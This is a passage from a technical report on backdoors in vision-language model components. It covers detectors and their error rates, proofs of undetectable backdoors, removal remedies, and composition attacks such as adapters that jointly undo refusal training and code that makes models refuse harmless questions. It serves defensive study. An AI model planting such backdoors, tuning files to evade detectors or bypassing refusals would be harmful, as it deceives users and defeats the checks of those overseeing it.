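$$\min_{m,\,t}\ \lVert m \rVert_1 \quad \text{so that the average of} \quad \cos\big(E(x'_p),\, E(x'_q)\big) \quad \text{is above } 0.99$$

Here $\lVert m \rVert_1$ is the sum of the mask's values, and the average covers all pairs of pictures $x_p$ and $x_q$ in a batch. The score is the size of the final mask divided by the largest possible size, and DECREE flags the encoder if the score is below 0.1. For the assistant's 336 by 336 pixel pictures, a score of 0.1 corresponds to a solid patch of about 106 by 106 pixels. A clean encoder normally needs a larger patch, because its vectors for different pictures are far apart and only a large change brings them together.

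The developer doesn't need the encoder's original training data, which is unpublished for an encoder like CLIP. DECREE also worked with pictures from a different collection.

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 444 encoders. It caught 330 of the 333 with backdoors and wrongly flagged 2 of the 111 clean ones. In all three misses, the attacker's target was text, such as a caption of the form "a photo of ...". With text targets, several captions can serve as the target, and the triggered vectors are less tightly grouped. Scanning a small encoder took 15–20 seconds.

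These are excellent results for strong backdoors with patch triggers. Where the target was a picture, the researchers included only backdoors with a success rate of at least 99%. All the encoders were ResNets, an older type of network than the vision transformer in the photograph assistant. In further tests, DECREE sometimes missed stealthier attacks and those whose trigger covers the whole picture. Liu and Zhang's two BadVision encoders, which have a whole-picture trigger, scored 0.220 and 0.498 and so passed.

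An attacker who knows about DECREE can also train the encoder to produce less similar outputs for pictures containing the trigger. When Feng and colleagues tried this on one encoder, its score rose to 0.14, high enough to pass, but the attack's success rate on one task fell from 99.9% to 69.9%. They present this as evidence that the detector is robust, but a backdoor that works more than two-thirds of the time would still be a serious problem for most users.

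### Checking each picture as it arrives

Some newer detectors check each incoming picture for a trigger while the system is in use, rather than judging the encoder itself. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds on the observation that an active trigger dominates the encoder's output vector, so covering other parts of the picture hardly changes it. Once enough of the trigger is covered, the backdoor switches off and the vector changes abruptly. With an ordinary picture, the vector changes gradually as more of the picture is covered.

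BackdoorIDS turns this into a test:

1. Divide the picture into a 16 by 16 grid and cover the squares one at a time in random order.
2. Run each version through the encoder, stopping when three-quarters of the squares are covered. After that, even ordinary pictures change abruptly.
3. Measure the average distance between the first five vectors and multiply it by a fixed factor, 50 for CLIP encoders. This sets how close two vectors must be to count as neighbours.
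4. Group the vectors with a standard clustering method. If they form more than one group, flag the picture.

The developer doesn't need training data, a clean encoder or knowledge of the trigger. Huang and colleagues compared the method with DeDe, a 2025 detector that trains a second network to rebuild each picture from its vector and flags those it rebuilds badly. The table shows the percentage of triggered pictures each method caught, then the percentage of clean pictures it wrongly flagged.

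| Attack | Encoder | DeDe | BackdoorIDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | ResNet-18 | 89.0 / 18.5 | 95.8 / 17.4 |
| Drupe | ResNet-34 | 69.9 / 20.9 | 82.8 / 19.2 |
| BadCLIP | CLIP ResNet-50 | 70.2 / 25.3 | 93.1 / 28.4 |
| BadCLIP | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 55.1 / 28.0 | 95.8 / 25.8 |
| BadVision | CLIP ViT-L-336px | 7.0 / 29.7 | 97.0 / 23.8 |

The last row is the most relevant to the photograph assistant, since it uses the same encoder design inside LLaVA-1.5. BackdoorIDS caught 97% of the pictures with BadVision's trigger and reduced the attack's success rate from 99% to 3%. DeDe caught almost none of them, partly because it has trouble rebuilding detailed photographs.

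But BackdoorIDS also flagged almost a quarter of the clean photographs. An assistant that refused to describe that many ordinary pictures would keep few users. When the wrongly flagged pictures were counted as failures, the caption score fell from 85.3 to 68.7. Huang and colleagues consider this an acceptable trade-off for security. They also report that using more than five vectors in the third step can bring false alarms close to zero while still catching more triggered pictures than earlier methods, so the default settings may not be the best choice for a public service.

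The check added about 3.2 seconds to the 9.9 seconds LLaVA-1.5 took to process a picture. It became much less reliable on heavily compressed pictures, and for the CLIP ViT-B/32 encoder, detection failed once the JPEG quality was below 40 out of 100.

A better use for such a detector might be to pick out suspicious pictures, which the developer could then run through OpenAI's original CLIP for comparison. BackdoorIDS would probably miss an altered connector because it examines only the encoder's vectors, which are normal if the encoder is clean.

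Some backdoors activate only when a visual trigger and a particular phrase in the question appear together. Searching for either one alone tends to fail. TIJO, another method from the TrojAI programme, searches for both together. It looks for the visual trigger as a change in the vectors that the image-processing part passes on, rather than reconstructing it in pixels. On a benchmark of models that answer questions about pictures, TIJO raised the AUC for these two-part backdoors from 0.6 to 0.92. The models used an older design that first detects objects and then combines them with the text, so the result may not hold for systems like LLaVA-1.5.

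### Natural trojans in clean models

Tuning a detector can reduce false alarms, but some clean models behave as if they had a backdoor. If most of the cows in a model's training pictures stand on grass, the model may learn to label pictures of grass as "cow". An attacker who notices this can exploit it like a deliberately inserted trigger. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural trojans" or "natural vulnerabilities".

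TrojAI's testers listed the clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had misjudged. In most of the first 12 rounds, these made up 4% to 14% of that round's clean models. The highest count was 36 out of 252, in a round on models that classify text as positive or negative. Half of those 36 were trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in use.

In several rounds, the misjudged models had also received more adversarial training than other clean models. Developers use this training to make models resist altered inputs, so publishers who take more care over security could be more likely to get false alarms. The testers found only a correlation, though, and not in every round.

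The testers then checked whether clean image classifiers contain something like a trigger. They used gradients to design small patches for traffic-sign pictures, similar in size and position to the planted triggers. Clean and backdoored models were about equally easy to fool with these patches. In some backdoored models, the search rediscovered the planted trigger. Excluding those cases, none of the patches worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers worked almost every time.

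The testers concluded that natural weaknesses are a different kind of problem from planted backdoors and did not distort the competition's results. The evidence supports this for TrojAI's image models, whose planted triggers were designed to be unusually reliable, but it generalizes poorly to encoders trained on web pictures. The apparently accidental birthday-cake pattern in the OpenCLIP encoder was about as reliable as a planted trigger, so a high success rate can't prove that an attacker was involved.

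The cause may not matter much to a user of the assistant, because anyone who knows about the weakness can exploit it, but it matters a great deal to a publisher accused of tampering.

### Overfitting and weaker backdoors

The competition also showed that detectors can easily become too specialised. The test team took detectors from three successive image-classifier rounds and ran each on the models from the other two. One team's detectors did well on the round they were built for and badly on the rounds before and after it. Another team's detectors became more general over time, but even the later ones lost accuracy on some earlier models.

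Some detectors scored very well on the released models and poorly on the hidden ones, which means they had partly memorised their examples. Teams did not score noticeably better on the regular hidden set than on the extra one, so there was little sign that they had learned the answers through repeated submissions. A separate analysis found that many detectors still worked after a change of architecture or dataset but were extremely sensitive to other details, such as the learning rate used to train the model under test. Developers who download an encoder usually don't know these details.

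DECREE and BackdoorIDS report results on encoders that the researchers chose themselves, so the published figures are probably optimistic. The methods may still work, but an independent test with hidden encoders might give lower figures.

Attackers may also accept a backdoor that works only some of the time. One success in five attempts may be enough if thousands of people use the assistant or the attacker can try many pictures. TrojAI's testers ran existing detectors on models with such weaker backdoors and got mixed results.

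In the first test, the models answered questions about a text. The planted answers in the original round scored at least 0.75 out of 1 when the trigger was present, while most of the weaker ones scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The detectors' median loss of AUC was surprisingly small, at less than 0.05.

The second test used 12 language models whose triggers all worked less than 95% of the time. The four best detectors from the April 2024 round had perfect scores on the original models, but their scores on the weaker backdoors varied widely, and the worst was roughly at chance. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, but the results show that a perfect score can depend on the attacker having implanted the backdoor thoroughly. One possible reason is that a tool like BAIT needs the model to continue the planted reply with high probability, which a half-learned backdoor may not produce.

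TrojAI had no round for pretrained image encoders or for connectors. Reese and colleagues also list audio and speech models, language models with more than about 7 billion weights, reasoning models and AI agents among the areas it covered little or not at all. Most of the early attacks were simple. The programme provides the best available evidence on how detectors perform under independent testing, but its scores cannot replace a test on the photograph assistant's encoder or connector.

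### What a result says about one model

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the models it flags. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 published models has a backdoor, and that a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. Nobody knows the real share of backdoored models, so the first figure is only an assumption. For 100,000 models, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
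|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged models have a backdoor, or about 1.8%. In general, if $p$ is the share of backdoored models, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$P(\text{backdoored} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

When backdoors are rare, the false-alarm rate matters more than the detection rate. Catching every backdoored model would raise the share of flagged models that are actually backdoored only from 1.8% to 2.0%, while cutting false alarms from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to 15%. Even with DECREE's rates, 330 of 333 backdoored encoders detected and 2 of 111 clean ones wrongly flagged, the share would be only about 5%.

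A flag is therefore a reason to investigate a model further, but hardly ever a reason to accuse its publisher. A second detector could help, though less than it would if detectors made their mistakes independently. If they did, and the second had the same error rates, both would flag 81 backdoored models and about 250 clean ones, so 24% of the models flagged twice would have a backdoor. In practice, the second detector would probably also flag the clean models that half of the TrojAI teams wrongly flagged.

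Trigger inversion has the advantage of producing a pattern that the developer can test. If DECREE flags the assistant's encoder, the developer can add the pattern to a few hundred new photographs and read the assistant's descriptions. If the assistant describes the same unrelated scene every time, the encoder is unsafe to use, whether or not somebody planted the weakness.

In this example, only 10 of the 94,915 models that passed the test have a backdoor, so passing lowers the risk from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500. That reduction depends on the 90% detection rate, which researchers measure on existing attacks. An attacker can download a public detector, run it on a backdoored file before release, and keep adjusting the file until it passes.

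Suppose attackers do this so well that the detector catches only 5% of their models. Of the 100 backdoored models, 95 now pass, along with the same 94,905 clean ones:

$$P(\text{backdoored} \mid \text{passed}) = \frac{95}{95 + 94{,}905} = \frac{1}{1{,}000}$$

The risk that the model is backdoored is the same after the test as before it, because the detector now flags backdoored and clean models equally often. It would still catch 90% of the older attacks its makers tested it on.

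## Whether the absence of a backdoor can be proved, and removal without detection

If an attacker adjusts a backdoor until it passes one detector, a better detector might still find it. But *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses methods from cryptography to prove that some kinds of network can contain backdoors that no practical detector can find. Its strongest proof doesn't cover an encoder like the photograph assistant's, and researchers have since tried to extend that proof to more realistic networks.

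### Backdoors that queries cannot find

Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly wants to sell applicants instructions for changing a few unimportant digits in their application so that the model approves it.

In the first construction, the company adds a digital signature check to the finished classifier. The altered model treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the company wants; otherwise it gives the original classifier's answer. Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature, so the bank could test the model for years without submitting one.

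This works on any classifier. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

The guarantee applies to an inspector who can query the model but not read its weights. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that someone who reads the weights can easily discover the signature check. Even then, without the private key, no efficient method can find an input on which the altered and original models disagree. Trigger inversion therefore cannot work against this backdoor, and an inspector would have to recognise the signature check itself.

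### Backdoors that reading the weights cannot find

The second guarantee is much stronger. Even an inspector who has every weight and all the training data can't do noticeably better than guessing whether the model has a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple types of network, each with one hidden layer of random weights that training never changes.

The company plants the backdoor by drawing those random weights from a slightly different distribution. In one of the two types, the hidden units are ReLUs, which replace negative values with zero. If $g$ is the list of weights for one unit and $d$ is the number of inputs, then

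$$\text{clean: } g \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\ I_d) \qquad\qquad \text{backdoored: } g \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\ I_d + \theta\, v v^{\top})$$

Here $v$ is a secret direction involving only a few inputs, and $\theta$ sets how much more the weights vary along it. When the company adds a multiple of $v$ to an input, many units produce unusually large values at once, which can change the answer. Detecting such a direction is called sparse PCA. Computer scientists believe no efficient algorithm can do this in the relevant range, because it would also solve a well-studied problem about finding hidden groups in random graphs. The other type of network uses cosine units, and its guarantee depends on the hardness of lattice problems, which also underlie newer encryption standards.

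No efficient test can certify that one of these networks is clean, because any such test that rejected most of the backdoored models would also reject most of the clean ones.

The company can run the declared training procedure on the declared data and still plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers. Anyone who repeated the training with the same numbers would get the same backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers, or that several parties could generate them together.

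Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, note that someone without the key to the cosine network's backdoor can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides, which limits the power the backdoor gives its owner.

### What does not follow for a vision transformer

A proof of this kind needs an exact description of clean weights. For fixed random weights, that description is the distribution they came from. Nobody can describe an ordinarily trained vision transformer's weights with a formula, and Eggen and colleagues call this an open problem. The 2022 result therefore doesn't show that an attacker can put an undetectable backdoor in CLIP, or that inspectors could find every backdoor there.

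Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, get closer to ordinary models. They start with a trained image classifier, leave its encoder unchanged, and alter the fully connected layers that turn the encoder's vector into a class. For a column of weights $w$, they compare

$$\text{clean reference: } w + \eta \qquad\qquad \text{backdoored: } w + \eta + \xi s$$

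where $\eta$ is random noise, $s$ is a secret sparse direction and $\xi$ is a random number. If sparse PCA is hard, no efficient algorithm can reliably tell the two apart. On a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, a set of everyday pictures in ten classes, the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time and accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 97.3%. It cost other models more. A ResNet-18 went from 86.8% to 78.3% on the same pictures.

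Eggen and colleagues object that the clean reference is a noisy copy, which ordinary training would not produce. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the noisy copy gives essentially the same answers as the original, so a detector that flagged it would be flagging a clean model. This is a good argument about detectors, but a developer who has the original release can see that the weights have changed and use the original instead. The guarantee is also asymptotic. An inspector's advantage shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider, but the proof gives no figure for a particular width, such as 1,024 units.

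The photograph assistant's connector looks more exposed to this method than its encoder, because the connector is a small stack of fully connected layers behind a frozen encoder. Choudhary and colleagues expect their argument about the weights to hold for other tasks, but they leave open whether an attacker could find working triggers for multimodal systems.

Eggen and colleagues take a direction the network has already learned that separates two classes, and strengthen the output layer's response to it. They conjecture, without proof, that nobody can detect this in practice. Averaged over eight pairs of classes, their triggers fooled clean vision transformers 58% of the time and backdoored ones 94% of the time, so a good part of the effect is an ordinary adversarial example.

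Bogdanov and colleagues prove the strongest guarantee, for a narrower class of networks. The distributions of clean and backdoored models are so close that even unlimited computing power would hardly help an inspector. The backdoor is a secret vector $z$ for which

$$M(x + z) \approx M(x) \quad \text{for every input } x$$

so the owner can change an input substantially while the model $M$ gives nearly the same output. The proof requires inputs made of whole numbers, a frozen first layer of random weights that compresses the input, and later layers that roughly preserve distances. CLIP doesn't qualify, because its first layer is trained and turns the 588 colour values in each square of the picture into 1,024 numbers.

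Bogdanov and colleagues also built a small encoder for pictures of clothing, whose first layer reduces $n = 784$ pixels to $m = 256$ numbers. The bound on the distance between clean and backdoored models is proportional to $\sqrt{m/n}$, apart from slowly growing factors. For this encoder, $\sqrt{m/n}$ is about 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the theorem gives only a weak guarantee at this size. They leave a precise estimate to future work.

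*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers neural networks more generally, but its result holds only if honest producers also obfuscate their models. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but nobody can work out how it works. The method is far too slow for practical use, and a developer would have good reason to refuse an obfuscated encoder.

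| Work | Models covered | What the inspector can see | What undetectability depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signature check | Any classifier | The model's answers | One-way functions |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random weights | One hidden layer of fixed random weights | All weights and training data | Lattice problems or sparse PCA |
| *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors* | Networks that honest producers also obfuscate | All weights | Secure obfuscation |
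| Choudhary and colleagues | Fully connected layers of trained classifiers, compared with noisy copies | All weights | Sparse PCA |
| Eggen and colleagues | Output layer of trained classifiers | All weights, but no clean copy | A conjecture |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Networks with a random, compressing first layer | All weights | No unproved assumption |

### Recognising the trigger when it arrives

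A developer who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor might still recognise an input that activates it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study when this is possible, using a game:

1. The attacker picks a clean function $f$ from a known class of functions, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
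3. The attacker picks a second function from the class, $f^*$, which gives a different answer on $x^*$ but disagrees with $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\ 1 - \Theta(\mathrm{VC} \cdot \varepsilon)\right)$$

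The VC dimension, written VC, is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For large neural networks, it is typically at least about the number of weights. With 300 million weights, the defender would need the backdoor to affect far fewer than one in 300 million ordinary inputs. An artificial noise pattern could easily be that rare, so a defence is still possible under the formula.

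The defender wins by training new functions on small random samples of the suspect function's answers. The samples are small enough that most contain no backdoored input, so most of the new functions learn the normal behaviour. The defender then compares their majority answer on the input in question with the suspect function's answer, and rejects the input if the two differ.

This is practical when the class is easy to learn. Decision trees allow a much faster defence, at least when all inputs are equally likely, because the defender only has to check whether the input reaches an unusually deep branch. By contrast, Christiano and colleagues show that no efficient defence works for the class of all circuits of reasonable size, if one-way functions and secure obfuscation exist. A large network can imitate such circuits, so a malicious producer might be able to build an encoder that nobody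 could defend efficiently. It is not known how hard it is to defend an encoder trained in the usual way.

Real attackers also choose their own triggers, which the game does not allow. Christiano and colleagues require the trigger to be chosen at random because otherwise the attacker could make the clean and backdoored cases look identical.

### Backdoors in the model's code

A model needs code that specifies how to combine its weights, and an attacker can put the backdoor in that code. Earlier work on these architectural backdoors dealt mainly with classifiers. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) extended them to models that process images and text. When the user's question contains a chosen word, the altered code adds a fixed vector to the model's intermediate results, which pushes the model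 towards the attacker's goal.

In one test, the backdoor was meant to make the model refuse harmless questions containing the word "image". Qwen3-VL-8B refused 100% of the triggered questions in two collections, and LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 98.7% and 99.8%. Accuracy on questions without the trigger did not change. Ordinary fine-tuning wouldn't remove the trigger detector, because the detector has no trainable weights.

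An attacker can distribute such code with the model. Hugging Face's library runs the publisher's code if the user sets `trust_remote_code`. Many legitimate models need this option, including Microsoft's Phi-3.5-vision, so a request to set it isn't suspicious in itself. The safetensors format doesn't prevent this, because the code is in a separate file.

Still, code is much easier to replace than weights. The photograph assistant's encoder and language model both run on standard library code, and a programmer can write the connector's two layers in a few lines. Briglia and colleagues store their added vector alongside the weights, so loading the file with the original code should also reveal an entry that the code doesn't use. If a model has a new architecture, the developer has no independent version of the code, and somebody has to read the publisher's.

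### Removal without detection

Washing your hands removes germs whether or not you can see them, and some methods treat backdoors the same way. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, start from an older idea about correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program $P$ adds and subtracts numbers modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$, choose a random number $u$ and compute

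$$(x + u) + (y - u)$$

using $P$ for all three operations. Each operation now has random-looking inputs, so the chance that at least one goes wrong is at most 45%, whatever $x$ and $y$ were. Repeating this with new values of $u$ and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. An attacker who had corrupted the answer for one particular $x$ and $y$ would gain nothing, because the user almost never asks $P$ for that sum directly.

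The same approach works for a model whose correct answers follow a linear function, because $f(x) = f(x + u) - f(u)$. The user combines the model's answers at many pairs of points, $x + u$ and $u$, chosen so that each point looks like an ordinary input. Goldwasser and colleagues prove versions of this that clean one answer at a time when the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function. Another version produces a complete clean model for yes-or-no functions with a simple enough structure, such as shallow decision trees.

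These methods only query the model, so they work regardless of how its producer built it, but they rely on substantial assumptions about the task. They don't apply to CLIP, because nobody knows a formula that gives the correct vector for one photograph from the vectors of random other photographs. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques might one day work on real models.

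### How well the practical remedies work

Fine-tuning on clean data is the simplest practical remedy. Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned the layers they had altered for 20 passes over 390 to 730 clean pictures. The table gives the attack success rate before and after:

| Pictures | Small convolutional network | ResNet-18 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 99.5% → over 99% | 93.5% → 40.3% | 99.6% → over 99% |
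| House numbers (SVHN) | 75.5% → 71.1% | 80.4% → 3.1% | 95.5% → 63.6% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 75.0% → 4.9% | 60.8% → 21.9% | 70.8% → 56.2% |

The vision transformer kept most of its backdoor in every case. Accuracy on clean pictures recovered quickly, rising from 85.2% to 92.9% after one pass for ResNet-18 on house numbers. This recovery could mislead a user into thinking the model was repaired.

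An attacker can also make a network resist fine-tuning. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can convert a network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but never changes under gradient descent, the standard training method. A developer would probably notice that training had no effect, but would then need another way to remove the backdoor.

Pruning removes weights or units that clean inputs hardly use, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. Eggen and colleagues tested it on their own backdoors, along with clipping (limiting the largest weights) and adding random noise to the weights. They applied each as strongly as they could without losing more than 5% of clean accuracy. These are the average success rates for their eight class pairs:

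| Model | Clean model, with trigger | Backdoored model | After pruning | After clipping | After noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 49% | 92% | 89% | 76% | 82% |
| Vision transformer | 58% | 94% | 87% | 88% | 85% |

Even a perfect remedy might leave the rate near the clean model's rate. For the vision transformer, pruning closed only about a fifth of the gap to that rate.

These experiments all altered classification layers, so they are indirect evidence about encoders. For CLIP, defences against BadCLIP have had conflicting results, which is a reason for caution. Wang and colleagues' alteration to a connector also largely survived further training on clean pictures.

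Distillation trains a new network to imitate the suspect network on clean inputs. Christiano and colleagues' voting defence is a form of distillation. For an encoder, the new network would learn to produce the same vectors for ordinary photographs, but would have little chance to learn how the suspect network reacts to an artificial noise pattern. A backdoor could carry over if its trigger occurs naturally in the photographs, like the birthday cake in Conceptual Captions.

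Input purification leaves the model alone and tries to destroy the trigger in each picture. One method, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the picture and averages the model's answers. It guarantees a stable answer only if the noise is large compared with the trigger. BadVision can change each of a picture's 338,688 colour values by up to 8 levels out of 255, which gives the trigger a total length of up to

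$$8 \times \sqrt{338{,}688} \approx 4{,}700 \text{ levels}$$

With normally distributed noise, the guarantee would require a standard deviation of about that size in every colour value, which would destroy the picture. Weaker noise might work in practice, but without a guarantee. Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) add that whoever planted the backdoor can also corrupt the model's answers for all the pictures near the target, so averaging those answers doesn't help.

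In 2022, the TrojAI programme expanded its research from detecting backdoors to removing them as well. Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a known backdoor without damaging the model's normal performance is still unsolved. The remedies tested in the programme can reduce the threat, but a defender can't be sure that no part of the backdoor remains.

### The cost of removal for a frozen encoder

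Fine-tuning, pruning and distillation change or replace weights the developer meant to keep frozen. The new encoder no longer matches OpenAI's hash, so the developer loses the one strong check available for that file. Stored image vectors become useless, and the connector will probably need more training. Purification and per-image detectors such as BackdoorIDS avoid these problems, but they slow the system or reject clean images.

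Developers who already train the encoder with the rest of the system lose less. Their training might weaken a backdoor, but the results for classifiers are too inconsistent for them to rely on this.

Eggen and colleagues point out that fine-tuning always removes a backdoor if it goes on long enough, because it eventually amounts to training the model again. OpenAI trained its largest CLIP vision transformer on 256 processors for 12 days, or about 74,000 processor-hours. Training everything in LLaVA-1.5 except the encoder took about 208 processor-hours, on newer chips. A small developer would therefore need hundreds of times as much computing to train a new encoder as to train the rest of the system, and would still need training data free of poisoned pictures.

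Switching to another producer's encoder takes far less training, because the developer would have to retrain only the connector and perhaps the language model. Thoroughly cleaning the old encoder could require much of the same retraining, with no assurance that the backdoor was gone. The replacement could have its own backdoor, but an attacker who had prepared a trigger for the old encoder would have to start again.

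## Whether checks on separate components add up to a safe system

Suppose the developer has checked the photograph assistant's encoder, connector, language model and adapter one at a time, and every file has passed. The natural conclusion is that the assistant is safe. Engineers call this kind of inference compositionality. *Modeling and Analysis of the Landing Gear System with the Generalized Contracts* (2021) defines it as inferring a property of a whole system from properties of its components, such as concluding that a system can't deadlock because none of its parts can. For the assistant, it would be

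$$\mathrm{safe}(E)\ \wedge\ \mathrm{safe}(C)\ \wedge\ \mathrm{safe}(L)\ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{safe}(L \circ C \circ E)$$

where $\circ$ means feeding one network's output into the next. A bill of materials with a test result beside each entry depends on this inference, and so does any detector that examines one file at a time. Recent experiments give good reasons to doubt it.

### A text backdoor that pictures can reach

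Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Skin*, start with a vision-language model that reacts to a trigger word in the user's question. Its image encoder is clean. They then look for a small change $\delta$ to a picture that makes one of the connector's output vectors resemble the vector for the trigger word $t$:

$$C(E(x + \delta))_i \approx \mathrm{emb}(t) \quad \text{for some position } i$$

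Because the language model processes image vectors and word vectors alike, the picture can activate the backdoor even if the question is harmless. The paper's experiments are better evidence that such pictures exist than its proof, which assumes that the encoder and connector are invertible. That is rarely true in practice.

The researchers planted backdoors in 13 open models from the LLaVA, InternVL, Qwen-VL and Gemma families. They trained LoRA adapters on text alone, which left the image encoder unchanged. Four kinds of trigger and four planted behaviours gave 208 backdoored versions. If $s$ is the share of answers that show the planted behaviour, the main score (when the image trigger raises that share) is

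$$\frac{s_{\text{image trigger}} - s_{\text{no trigger}}}{s_{\text{text trigger}} - s_{\text{no trigger}}}$$

Most scores were above 0, and several were above 1, which means the image worked better than the original word. The scores are relative, so if the word and the image each work only 20% of the time, the score is 1. The paper's headline figure, an improvement of up to 330% on a Gemma 3 model, is also relative.

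In a more practical test on eight backdoored models, the researchers searched for a working alteration of each of 100 real photographs, with at most 500 steps per photograph. They succeeded with all the photographs on a 13-billion-weight LLaVA-1.6, with 83% and 48% on two small InternVL-3 models, and with only 4% on two others. They found no working trigger on the remaining three, so the attack is possible but far from dependable. It also requires the model's weights and the trigger word, though someone who had planted the backdoor in a public adapter would have both.

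This doesn't disprove the inference, because the language model was unsafe from the start. But it shows that a tester can't assume a backdoor responds only to the type of input used to plant it. If the developer knew the trigger word and blocked it in users' questions, a picture could still activate the backdoor. Testing the encoder would not help, because the encoder works correctly.

### Backdoors that wait for the customer

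*BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a different kind of attack, which Help Net Security reported on in June 2026 in *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*. The customer keeps the downloaded image classifier frozen and customizes it by training a visual prompt, such as a border of pixels that surrounds every picture and adapts the classifier to a new task. The backdoor activates only when a picture has both the trained prompt and a small white square in the corner.

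The attacker learns a prompt as the customer would, then trains the classifier to give the chosen answer when the prompt and the square appear together, and repeats both steps. With a ResNet-50 classifier, the attack succeeded on 98.7% of pictures of everyday objects, 99.2% of house numbers and 96.9% of satellite pictures. Without a prompt, the square produced the attacker's answer 0.1% of the time, the same as in a clean model.

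The attacker has to know roughly what the customer will use the classifier for. When the researchers prepared a smaller classifier with a different collection of pictures of everyday objects, the attack still succeeded 97.6% of the time. When they used photographs of faces, it succeeded 79% of the time, but the customer's classifier got only 11.5% of ordinary pictures right. That is about what guessing among ten classes would give, so a customer would probably discard the classifier.

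The attack can also leave clues. The ResNet-50 prepared for everyday objects scored 72% on its original task, compared with 76% for the clean version, so a customer who checked the published figure might notice the drop. The attacker had already trained it on pictures similar to the customer's, so it scored 91% on the customer's task, compared with 52% for the clean version, and few customers would see a higher score as a sign of tampering.

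Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, demonstrate a backdoor that ordinary fine-tuning does activate:

1. The attacker fine-tunes several copies of an encoder on data like the customer's, and computes a faint pattern that fools the copies but not the original.
2. The attacker trains the encoder on the expected task and the backdoor together.
3. The attacker trains the encoder to stop reacting to the pattern, then publishes it.

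Fine-tuning on the customer's clean data brings the reaction back. With a ResNet-50 and satellite images, the attack success rate rose from 0.01% before fine-tuning to 87% afterwards. Jin and colleagues think the second step is essential because it ties the backdoor to features that the customer's training needs and so tends not to erase.

In a harder test, the attacker and customer used different collections of satellite pictures. The stricter rate excludes pictures the model would have assigned to the attacker's class anyway.

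| Encoder | Accuracy on clean pictures | Attack success rate | Stricter rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 89.0% | 94.1% | 87.5% |
| CLIP | 92.3% | 61.0% | 48.9% |
| DINOv2 | 91.3% | 55.8% | 39.7% |

The attack does not transfer to every similar task. For an encoder prepared for house numbers, the stricter rate was 45% on house numbers but 0.04% after the customer fine-tuned the encoder on handwritten digits, even though both tasks use the same ten labels. All these tests used classifiers, so they are only indirect evidence about systems that answer questions.

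DECREE, the encoder detector, flagged none of the five ResNet-50 models it scanned, before or after fine-tuning. A newer detector, CLIP-Inspector, flagged all five backdoored CLIP models, and its repair cut the attack success rate to about 2%. CLIP-Inspector works only on CLIP, which suits the photograph assistant.

Freezing the encoder avoids the fine-tuning that activates this backdoor, but BadBone depends on a frozen model, so neither freezing nor fine-tuning is safe in general. Reusing a backdoored model for a task its attacker didn't expect may expose the attack. *Backdoor Complications* (2026) found that triggered inputs often made language models give odd, arbitrary answers on unrelated tasks, but that attackers can remove most of this effect through training.

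### Stacking, merging and quantising

The clearest counterexample to the inference is a pair of adapters in *Colluding LoRA* (2026). One adapter is for mathematics and the other changes writing style. Their training has three aims, where $W_0$ is the original weight matrix and each $BA$ is one adapter:

| Weights in use | What the training rewards on harmful requests |
|---|---|
| $W_0 + B_1A_1$ | Refusal |
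| $W_0 + B_2A_2$ | Refusal |
| $W_0 + B_1A_1 + B_2A_2$ | Compliance |

On Qwen2.5-7B, neither adapter alone led to any harmful answers on a standard set of requests. With both loaded, the model complied with 91% or 100% of the requests, depending on the program used to judge the answers. It complied less often on a second set, which hadn't been used in training. The combination was enough to cause this without a trigger, so it isn't a backdoor in the usual sense.

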